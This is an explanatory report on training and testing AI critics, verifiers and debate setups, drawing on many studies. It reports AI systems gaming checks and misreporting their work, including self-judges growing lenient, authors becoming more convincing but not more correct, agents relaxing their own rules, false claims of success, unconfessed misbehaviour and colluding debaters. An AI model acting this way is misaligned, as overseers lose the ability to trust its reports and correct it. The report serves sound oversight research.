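If competition encourages tricks, it may be better for the models to work together. In collaborative disagreement resolution, which borrows from human mediation, models with different answers look for the exact point where they disagree and examine the evidence about it. They either reach agreement or give the judge whatever they still dispute. In a test with non-expert models as judges, this process led to the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. The comparison is hard to interpret because debate scored so low. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would have done about as well as debate, so the cooperative process may have beaten only a poor version of it.

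A theoretical argument also favors cooperation. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn to solve but cooperating debaters can learn with a fixed number of mistakes. A debater trying to win may keep giving the judge arguments that reveal nothing new about how the judge decides, while cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that teach them the most.

But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and debate is supposed to work when nobody can assume the models share that goal. Two untrustworthy models could cooperate to hide something from the judge, whereas a reward for winning gives at least one of them a reason to look for what the other left out.

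### What debate training would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument would require if a developer had trained a very capable AI system through debate. The UK AI Security Institute based one of its research agendas on the gaps they identified.

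Part of the case concerns the reward. The developer would need good human input, because the procedure depends on people answering the small disputed questions correctly. Liu's results are discouraging on this point, and Lechner's worst cases suggest that even occasional errors could be damaging. The developer would also need a solution to obfuscated arguments, possibly prover-estimator debate, and a guarantee that the model explores enough strategies. Training can reward only the strategies a model tries, so it might never reinforce honest ones if the model rarely tries or deliberately avoids them.

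According to Buhl and colleagues, meeting these conditions would solve outer alignment, the problem of making the reward favour the behaviour people want. A model could still learn to do something else that happened to earn high rewards during training. To address this, they propose continuing to train the model while it is in use, so that new verdicts can correct it when its behaviour drifts.

This last step works only in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little harm before training corrects them. Writing ordinary research reports might qualify, but approving an irreversible action would not, because a single wrong approval could do the damage before the developer could retrain the model.

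## How can a model be trained to raise real objections?

Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for winning debates, and it learned to nitpick even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. A critic's reward can easily matter more than its instructions, so developers need a reward that favours real objections over invented ones.

### What each reward pays for

Suppose a critic can approve a piece of work, report a real fault in it, or invent one. The table shows the critic's reward for each action under four possible reward schemes.

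| Critic earns points for | Approving sound work | Inventing a fault in sound work | Approving faulty work | Reporting a real fault | Inventing a fault in faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the author | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting any fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving the right verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Objections that are true | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A critic rewarded for agreeing with the author does best by approving everything. If it instead earns a point for any fault it reports, it does best by always objecting, and it has no reason to look for real faults because invented ones earn just as many points.

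Rewarding correct verdicts is better, but a critic can still earn the full reward on faulty work by rejecting it for an invented reason. It can also learn to approve everything if most of the training examples are sound. When 80% are sound and each correct verdict earns one point, a critic that can't tell sound work from faulty work averages 0.8 points by approving everything and 0.2 by rejecting everything.

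Scoring each objection against the truth removes both failures. The critic now does best by approving sound work and reporting the real fault in faulty work. If it is unsure, its best choice depends on the penalty for an invented fault, which is 1 in the table. With a penalty of c and a probability p that the objection is true, objecting earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

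The critic should object when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty for a false objection, c, is 1, and more than 75% confident if c is 3. A higher penalty reduces invented objections but causes the critic to miss more faults. The developer has to choose that penalty and, more importantly, find a way to tell which objections are true.

### What false criticism costs

The right penalty for an invented objection depends on how much damage it does. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, measured that damage by having a critic object to every answer an author gave. The author was then told to revise its answer only if the criticism warranted it. In the main experiments, the same model played both roles.

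GPT-4o's initial accuracy was 96.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It fell to 76.0% after a vague complaint that the answer looked wrong, and to 54.6% when the critic made up studies and statistics. Reasoning models lost much less accuracy. The same invented evidence lowered o4-mini's accuracy only from 97.6% to 95.4%.

The critic with invented evidence also led GPT-4o to fix 58% of its wrong answers. But so few were wrong to begin with that these fixes raised its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while abandoning right answers lowered it by about 44. Constant objection does less harm when the author is usually wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, GPT-4o fell only from 44.1% to 33.9%. A more conversational critic even raised the score of one small model, Gemma 3 12B, from 32.6% to 36.7%.

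These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a critic needs to be. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o abandoned about 46% of its right answers and fixed 58% of its wrong ones. If those rates held for any objection, a critic would raise accuracy only if more than about 44% of its objections were to wrong answers. Only 3.5% of the objections were to wrong answers when the critic objected to everything.

Ming and colleagues also tested critics that quoted real web pages, and most of the strongest models lost more than half their accuracy. Some of this loss may not reflect real mistakes, because the researchers kept only questions for which a search repeatedly found evidence for a different answer. One question was which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer was plastic soda bottles, but the critic argued for aluminium cans, since aluminium smelters use coke made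 from crude oil.

### Noticing a fault and naming it

Some early critic models learned by imitating people, including those that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained on human critiques of short summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw the model's critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries, compared with 27% for people without them. The help didn't noticeably lower the quality of people's own critiques, since the summaries' writers considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without.

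The same models also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw, which let the researchers compare detecting a flaw with describing it. They had a model write two summaries and chose one using either the model's yes-or-no judgement or people's ratings of how serious a flaw its written critique had found. If the yes-or-no judgement picks better summaries, the model may be detecting problems that its critiques leave out.

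Selecting outputs with the yes-or-no judgement worked better than selecting them with the critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for larger models.

Saunders and colleagues think their models may have left relevant knowledge unexpressed. But they also suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of people whose summaries tended to have more flaws. It would then be guessing from the style, with no specific flaw to report. Rewarding the right verdict could reinforce such guesses, which is another reason to score the objections themselves.

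Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used self-critique to produce training data. A model first answered a request designed to elicit harmful content, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then instructed it to identify specific ways its answer was harmful, and after that to rewrite the answer. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

The request for a critique assumed that the answer was harmful, so the critic was assigned to oppose it, and nothing in this stage of training rewarded the critic for accuracy. The researchers found that the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. For large models, then, the critique was close to performative, and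 the instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the reduction in harm.

### Planted faults

It's easier to score an objection when someone has planted the fault and knows where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the code, partly on whether each critique caught the bug and whether it invented others. A second model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward.

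CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this is because contractors agreed less about the quality of a critique when they had no known bug to compare it with.

However, CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

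predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

Raising λ favours longer critiques, much like lowering the penalty c in the payoff analysis. The researchers didn't know which value of λ would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones, partly because they often deleted its comments.

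The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some contractors that sound answers were flawed.

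Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to produce the faulty work instead of paying people to do it. One large model alternated between the roles of a "helpful" prover, which had to write correct solutions to school maths problems, and a "sneaky" prover, which had to write wrong ones. In both roles, its solutions had to be ones that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, and each new round added the provers' latest solutions to its training data.

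One version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution was right for its role, and a fixed −2 otherwise. This worked poorly, possibly because the sneaky prover's solutions had a recognisable style that the verifier could detect without checking the mathematics. Another version put more emphasis on convincing the verifier. With V′ as the verifier's score minus the average for that problem and role, the prover earned

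- V′ if the score was above average and the solution was right for the role
- −V′ if the score was above average but the solution was wrong for the role
- −1 if the score was not above average.

With this reward, the verifier generally became harder to fool over successive rounds. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work.

However, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Poor training settings could explain this, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, the method may work badly when a model checks the work of its own copy. The verifier also gives only a score, which doesn't show the author what to fix.

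*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar design for made-up facts. It trains a detector against a generator whose goal is to write hallucinations the detector will miss.

### A second check on the objections

Proofs are harder to check automatically than sums because many have no final result to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If its reply was in the right format, it earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's prediction.

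Like any reward for the right verdict, this one could go to a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score but invented the faults. So Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 received no reward even if its score was right.

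The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's ratings had also been part of the reward, so the increase may partly reflect better analyses and partly the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then trained an author to assess its own proofs. Before this training, when the author had to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They gave it this reward for replies in the right format:

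reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the author gives its own proof, and m is a rating from 0 to 1 of the author's self-assessment. If the verifier is right and gives an honest self-assessment full marks, that assessment earns at least as much reward as a claim of perfection.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Author claims a perfect proof | Author gives the same score as the verifier |
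|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The author gets far more reward for a correct proof than for a bad one whose faults it admits, so its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering.

But the reward depends on the verifier's judgment, not on whether the proof is sound. If the author reports a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed, it earns 0.76 instead of the 1.00 it would have earned for claiming the proof was perfect. This kind of mistake is especially likely if the two models tend to miss the same flaws, and Shao and colleagues started the author's training from a copy of the verifier.

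Mathematicians provided independent evidence by grading the final model's best proofs on recent competition problems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and it typically identified the real faults in its proofs of the others.

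This is strong evidence that training can make a model's check on its own work informative, at least for competition mathematics with a lot of computation. It's unclear how much of the success came from the reward for honest self-assessment, since the model also had an improved verifier and many attempts.

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which describes a method where the model answers and then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

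The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, it would have failed to report 44% of its misbehaviour. The method also needs a grader that can recognise a false confession.

### Objections that help the author

An objection can be true but too vague to help the author fix anything, so developers can also reward the critic when the author's revision is better than the original. But they can't safely rely on that reward alone, because an author may improve its work after reading an inaccurate critique, as happened in *Constitutional AI*.

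*Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it for correct verdicts. The second rewards it for helping the author revise, with a constraint to keep its verdicts accurate. The constraint is meant to prevent the critic from objecting too rarely or too often.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) provides some evidence for combining the two rewards. It compares critics of computer-generated web pages that were trained from the same model on the same data but with different rewards. Critics rewarded for both correct verdicts and useful feedback did better than critics rewarded for only one. The reward for correct verdicts mattered more on one benchmark and the reward for useful feedback mattered more on the other, so developers may not be able to predict which one they can drop.

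### Training the author and critic together

Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether critics would keep improving if reinforcement learning trained both the author model and the critic model. Later studies show that joint training can push the two towards agreement.

The clearest example is *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), in which one model writes answers, checks them against a list of requirements, and earns rewards for passing its own check. It can increase its reward by writing better answers or by checking more leniently. In the simplest version, the checker began approving almost everything, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

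The model writing the answers can also learn to make wrong ones more convincing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths with itself as the judge. The judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, but the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. The judge must have approved at least 64% of the wrong answers before training and at least 92% after.

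A more lenient judge can't fully explain this, because judges from other model families also became more likely to approve the answers. After the first round of training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they hadn't all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. So adding a critic from another company may not solve the problem once the author has learned to be persuasive. The effect was weaker for a Llama judge that was stricter from the start.

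Agents that check one another's work can also drift towards agreement. *PROVE* (2026) describes how. An agent rejects some work without consulting the log it's supposed to use as evidence, then receives feedback that the rejection was wrong. It writes itself a note relaxing the rule, approves the work next time, and earns a reward. Training the agents to rely on verified evidence more than halved the frequency of such notes, and the agents rarely acted on the ones they still wrote. This happened even though the trained agents rejected work more often and so received more than three times as much feedback contradicting their rejections (164 instances, compared with 50).

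But freezing the critic isn't necessarily safer. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the author improved. Training both of them reduced the verifier's errors and improved the author's results on all five benchmarks. The method chooses training examples based on the model's confidence, which may have helped prevent a collapse.

The error rate in that study combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so it can't rule out that the verifier became more lenient. Even a verifier that approves everything makes fewer errors as the author improves, because there is less faulty work to approve. Separate error rates for sound and faulty work would show whether it did become more lenient.

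Whether a model drifts towards leniency or nitpicking seems to depend mainly on the reward. The model in *Soft-SVeRL* was rewarded for approving its own work and became lenient, whereas Kenton's group rewarded one model for opposing its own solutions and it became nitpicky. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier was first trained on mathematicians' scores, avoided both problems well enough to produce excellent proofs. In the last two rounds of training, though, the models themselves produced all the new labels through repeated checks. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't say how often the checks approved sound proofs or faulty ones.

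## How can a rubber stamp be detected, and can outside evidence replace an opponent?

The simplest way to measure how often a check approves sound and faulty work is to add faults to copies of sound work, then run the check on the originals and the copies.

### Planting known faults

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted faults in logs of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated hospital records system, such as ordering a dose of potassium. Each of the 416 faulty logs was a copy of a correct one with a single error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing blood test. Six models judged the faulty and correct versions separately, and Ghafouri scored them by

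discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

Judges who saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged roughly half of the faulty logs, but they also flagged 56% of the correct ones. Counting only the faults caught would have made this useless check look mediocre. The judges' discrimination was about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, because the faulty and correct versions looked identical to them. Discrimination across all errors rose to 0.75 when they saw the agent's actions and reasoning and the hospital system's replies.

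In 9 of 40 approvals that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge approved the log even though its own explanation acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing scientific papers, similarly reports that some planted errors appeared in the system's log but not in its final review. A test should therefore score what the judge receives, not the critic's intermediate notes.

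Planted faults are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. For the kinds of planted error that a model had to judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the faulty answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were naturally wrong. The first figure overstates how well the system detected planted errors, because it had already withheld a third or more of the same answers before the errors were planted. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every paper-reviewing system tested also did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted.

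Scoring the objections can also go wrong. Song counted any finding that matched no planted error as false, even if it was a real defect in the original work. But many unmatched findings are made up. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched academic papers for planted absurdities and reported a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of them. Ghafouri's paired design partly avoids the scoring problem, because a judge gets no credit for flagging an original defect in both versions.

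The share of faulty work is usually much higher in a test than in practice, which makes a judge's warnings look more reliable than they will be. Ghafouri estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of the logs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. A single run can also mislead. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a model judged 504 sets of evidence five times each and gave the same verdict every time on only 396 of them.

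### The same work under another name

Developers can measure a model's leniency toward its own work by having it judge its mistakes twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new conversation that presents the work as someone else's. Khullar's group used this method.

A rubber stamp can pass this test, because a model that approves everything treats its own work and others' work alike. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports results close to this. Its three judges showed almost no preference for answers from their own model families, but each accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw, excluding those in one model's answers.

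### Which way answers change

A model that reviews its own answer can keep a right answer, spoil it, fix a wrong answer or leave it wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, turn these four outcomes into two measures. The confidence level is the share of initially right answers that are still right after review. The critique score is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. If A is the accuracy before review,

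accuracy after review = A × confidence level + (1 − A) × critique score

The table gives their results for three models on school maths, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence level | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 |

DeepSeek's review was nearly a rubber stamp. GPT-4 Turbo corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell because it had started with about 15 times as many right answers as wrong ones. It gained 1.5 percentage points from corrections and lost 3.0 from changing right answers to wrong ones.

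Telling a model to be more critical mostly raises its critique score and lowers its confidence level. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama 3 8B had a confidence level of 90.9% and a critique score of 29.3% when the researchers just asked the question again. With a prompt that encouraged it to find errors, its confidence level was 67.8% and its critique score was 48.7%. With one that encouraged confidence, they were 96.2% and 14.6%. According to the formula, the critical prompt would have left its school-maths accuracy at about 69%, lower than before the review. Yang and colleagues improved both measures at once by training models on examples of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

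Neither measure shows that a model checked anything. Suppose a model ignores its first answer and starts over, with a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one. If half the questions are easy, its confidence level is 75% and its critique score is 37.5%, which looks like a moderately selective review. But its accuracy stays at 60%, and the two measures differ only because right first answers come mostly from easy questions. Asking again, as Yang's group did, could produce some of this effect. To rule it out, researchers need to compare the review with a second attempt by a model that can't see its first answer.

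Yes-or-no questions are especially misleading. A model that always reverses its answer gets a perfect critique score on them, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Developers often know a critic's approval rate but not how much of the author's work is right. The selective checker from the start of this report approved 78 of 100 answers, 72 of them right and 6 wrong. A checker that approved 78 of the same 100 answers at random would on average approve about 62 right ones and 16 wrong ones. A developer who knew only the approval rate couldn't tell the two checkers apart.

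Agreement after a discussion has the same problem. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 100 questions, and each is right on 20 of those. They then discuss them until they agree on all 100. If they settle on the right answer to 30 of the disputed questions, each model gains 10 right answers, but if they do so on only 10, each loses 10. Agreement rises from 60% to 100% in both cases, so we can tell consensus on the truth from disagreement collapse only by checking the answer key.

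Even the answer key doesn't show why the models changed their answers. They may have followed the better argument or the majority. Both can produce the same results as long as the majority is usually right, but the results differ when it's wrong.

### Arguments or numbers

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 130 cases in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review. Each model first analysed a case alone, then revised its analysis using a checklist. It then revised again after reading eight other models' analyses and a summary of the majority's positions. Comparing the two revisions helps separate the influence of the other models from the effect of taking a second look.

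In a follow-up with 11 of the models, the researchers inverted the figures for how strongly the other models agreed but left their arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano changed by at most 1.5 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's changed by 11.6 and Qwen3-8B's by 7.3.

The three stable models were apparently using the arguments, because their scores fell by 2.6 to 2.7 points in another condition that gave them only two weak analyses to read. Their scores would probably not have fallen if they had held steady by ignoring everyone.

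The results for the other two are harder to interpret. Their scores rose when the figures were wrong, even though the benchmark is meant to reward resistance to a wrong consensus. Each score combines many measures, so a change of 11.6 points doesn't show how often Mistral abandoned a right answer. The follow-up is good evidence that some models respond to the numbers, but weaker evidence about how much harm this does.

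A more basic problem with the main benchmark is that 100 of its 130 cases have no single right answer. For those cases, part of the score is based on the consensus of 28 models, used as an approximation of the truth. Three other models reviewed the consensus and judged it wrong on 43 of 650 claims, but they may have missed mistakes that they share with it. The follow-up with inverted figures avoided some of this difficulty by using only the 30 cases with known answers.

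A developer could test a critic on work with known faults. After the critic makes a correct objection, the author replies with either a strong or a weak argument, which either one model or five then repeat. If the critic withdraws its objection when five models repeat a weak argument but not when one does, it is responding to the number of models rather than the argument. The test should also include invented objections, which the critic should withdraw when a single model gives a good reply. Otherwise, a critic that never withdraws an objection would pass.

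### A sceptical judge without the facts

A critic can resist pressure and still lack the information it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a web page to get more people to sign up. A program that the agent couldn't access simulated the visitors and counted sign-ups. After each edit, one of three gates decided whether to keep it:

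- the agent's own verdict
- a stronger model that read the page and the edit, with instructions to reject any edit without good evidence for it
- the simulator's count.

The researchers ran each version three times with six edits per run, so each gate judged 18 edits and the whole experiment had 54. The table gives counts calculated from the reported percentages. In every version, 10 of the 18 edits failed to increase sign-ups.

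| Gate | Unhelpful edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Share of accepted edits that were unhelpful | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 56% | 76.7 |
| Sceptical judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 44% | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 edits were improvements, so its verdict was a rubber stamp. Every unhelpful edit that the agent or the sceptical judge accepted reduced sign-ups. The judge accepted only 4 of the 10 unhelpful edits, but it also rejected 3 of the 8 improvements. Its approval raised the chance that an edit was an improvement from 44% to 56%. With so few edits, the difference in acceptance rates between improvements and unhelpful edits could easily be due to chance.

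The simulator has a perfect record by definition, because the same count determined which edits to keep and which were improvements. The researchers had also chosen how the simulated visitors would respond to features such as text length, while the judge had to guess. The judge once rejected an edit that removed email verification, on the grounds that this would only increase unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the edit as an improvement, but many real companies would have agreed with the judge.

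A second task is better evidence that the problem was missing information. The page had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field and containing 40 to 80 words. The judge could now verify success by reading the page, and it accepted no unhelpful edits. The agent, judging its own work, still accepted every edit, including those that met no further requirement. Scepticism seems to have helped only when the judge could see what to be sceptical about, much as in Ghafouri's hospital logs.

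Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, audited claims of success on a live platform shared by many AI agents. They checked 10 specific code fixes that a coordinating agent had announced, and couldn't confirm 4 of them in the files the announcements named.

The audit covered only 10 claims, all from one agent, so it shows very little about how often agents make false claims. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The four failures are also ambiguous. In two, the relevant code was in a different file from the one named, and in a third it was in a different directory. In the fourth, the researchers couldn't reproduce their own failing verdict. So none of the four is a clear case of a claimed fix that was never made. The researchers didn't run the code, so the six confirmed fixes might not work. They also operate the agent they audited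 and did all the checking themselves.

### The argument for outside checks

Park and Choi argue that when success depends on something outside the conversation, improving the judge isn't enough, and the check has to measure the outcome directly. This competes with the idea that valid self-evaluation needs disagreement. If two models debate whether a customer's refund went through and neither can see the payment records, they are mostly debating whose account sounds more plausible.

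Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false claims of success by AI agents in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents that failed at a task still claimed success 45% of the time in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. They did so only 3% of the time in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so Advani doesn't attribute the whole difference to the customer's ability to check.

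Model judges were bad at spotting the false claims. Across five judges and five prompts, no combination had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judges had the full task requirements. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier, trained on which words and phrases appeared in conversations with known outcomes, reached 0.83 on new tasks.

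The classifier learned from outcomes and did not disagree with anyone in a meaningful sense, which supports the rival view. The telecom result also suggests that agents might make fewer false claims when someone can check them, so outside checks may prevent false claims as well as catch them.

However, whoever runs an outside check has to know where to look, and an opponent can help with that, as the debaters did in the invoice example and Elasky's critic did for the code. Disagreement then identifies claims to check, and the outside evidence is used to decide between them.

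If developers know exactly which kinds of flaw to look for, they may not need an opponent to find them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares a language model with a fixed script on 24 medical prediction models, each with a planted flaw. The language model found 23 flaws and the script found all 24. But the script relied on a list of established medical risk factors, so someone had already supplied part of the knowledge needed to find the flaws.

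### What tests and proofs miss

Outside checks are most common in programming, where developers can run tests, and in mathematics, where many problems have known answers and a program can verify a formal proof. A company can also count its sales or check a database to see whether an agent booked a flight.

Each of these checks covers only part of what people want checked. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. A test can miss a fault even when it runs the faulty code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault, which makes the program behave wrongly, from detecting it, which also requires the test to flag that behaviour as wrong. For example, a test that only checks that a tax calculator returns a number will pass even if the number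 is wrong.

The same gap appeared in Ghafouri's study. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted faults, but it accepted all 38 logs with a missing blood test because it checked only the final answer and the orders. Similarly, Park and Choi's simulator rewarded removing email verification because it counted only sign-ups.

A model that writes the check for its own work is still evaluating itself indirectly. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programs that decide whether a task has been completed correctly. The 222 tasks involved calling software tools, changing data in simulated apps and fixing code. The researchers then ran each program on unseen solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

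The programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Their main score is

100 × (share of valid solutions accepted + share of invalid solutions rejected − 1)

which gives 0 to a program that always returns the same verdict and 100 to a perfect one. GPT-6 Astra's programs came first with 62.1. They accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and at most 5.4% of invalid ones, so on average an approval multiplied the odds that a solution was valid by at least 12.

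That is a much better approval than the selective checker's, but the average combines two very different kinds of program. In a separate set of programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote, about a third rejected every solution to their task. These accounted for more than 93% of the valid solutions that the set wrongly rejected. Such a program is a purely indiscriminate objector. If a developer used it to select training data, it would discard every good example for that task, including approaches that the developer hadn't thought of.

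Many of the programs failed because the model had misread what the task allowed. One banking task allowed the agent to look up a customer's past disputes, but the model left the lookup off its list of permitted actions. Its program then rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test the program first, but its test solution didn't include the lookup, and it never got that solution to pass.

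Yin and colleagues found two kinds of failure in the 16 programs they examined closely. In eight cases, the model had tested its program only on solutions that fit its mistaken assumption. In the other eight, the model had submitted a program that had never accepted a complete solution in testing. The second kind is easy to fix by requiring the program to accept at least one solution already known to be right. Fixing the first kind takes a valid solution that doesn't fit the model's assumption, and another model might supply one if it interprets the task differently. Yin's group didn't test this, but a second model that makes different mistakes could be valuable even if an ordinary program does the final check.

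The checks in established benchmarks can be faulty too. The researchers began with 267 tasks and excluded 45 because of errors in the original graders or answer keys. In 35 of those, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. A developer therefore has to test an outside check on work already known to be good or bad.

### Where no outside check exists

No program can settle whether an essay's argument is persuasive or a research plan is worth funding. Developers can still check parts of such work, including quotations, sums and citations, and leave the remaining judgements to models or people.

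In Ghafouri's study, a program with fixed rules caught every missing blood test but none of the 60 orders with the wrong medical code, while a majority of the six judges caught all 60. Together, they caught 97% of all the planted faults, compared with 71% for the program alone and 87% for the judges alone. The study can't show how many correct logs the combination would reject in practice, because Ghafouri selected the correct logs partly for passing the program's rules.

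The judges may be weakest on the faults that fixed rules can't catch. In *EngTrace*, the fixed checks caught none of the planted conceptual errors in engineering solutions, and the four judges tested clearly identified at most about a third. An opponent could help if it had information the judges lacked, but the judges would still have to decide whether its objection was right.

Sometimes an outside check comes later, when a forecast comes true or fails, or when other researchers try to reproduce a result, as they may. Developers can record a critic's verdicts and score them once the outcomes are known, though this won't prevent damage from mistakes made before then. For work that never produces a clear outcome, developers can have experts plant faults in sound examples and measure how often the critic approves the sound and faulty versions. This test relies on the experts' judgement of what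 is sound, and the critic will probably do worse on mistakes that nobody planted.
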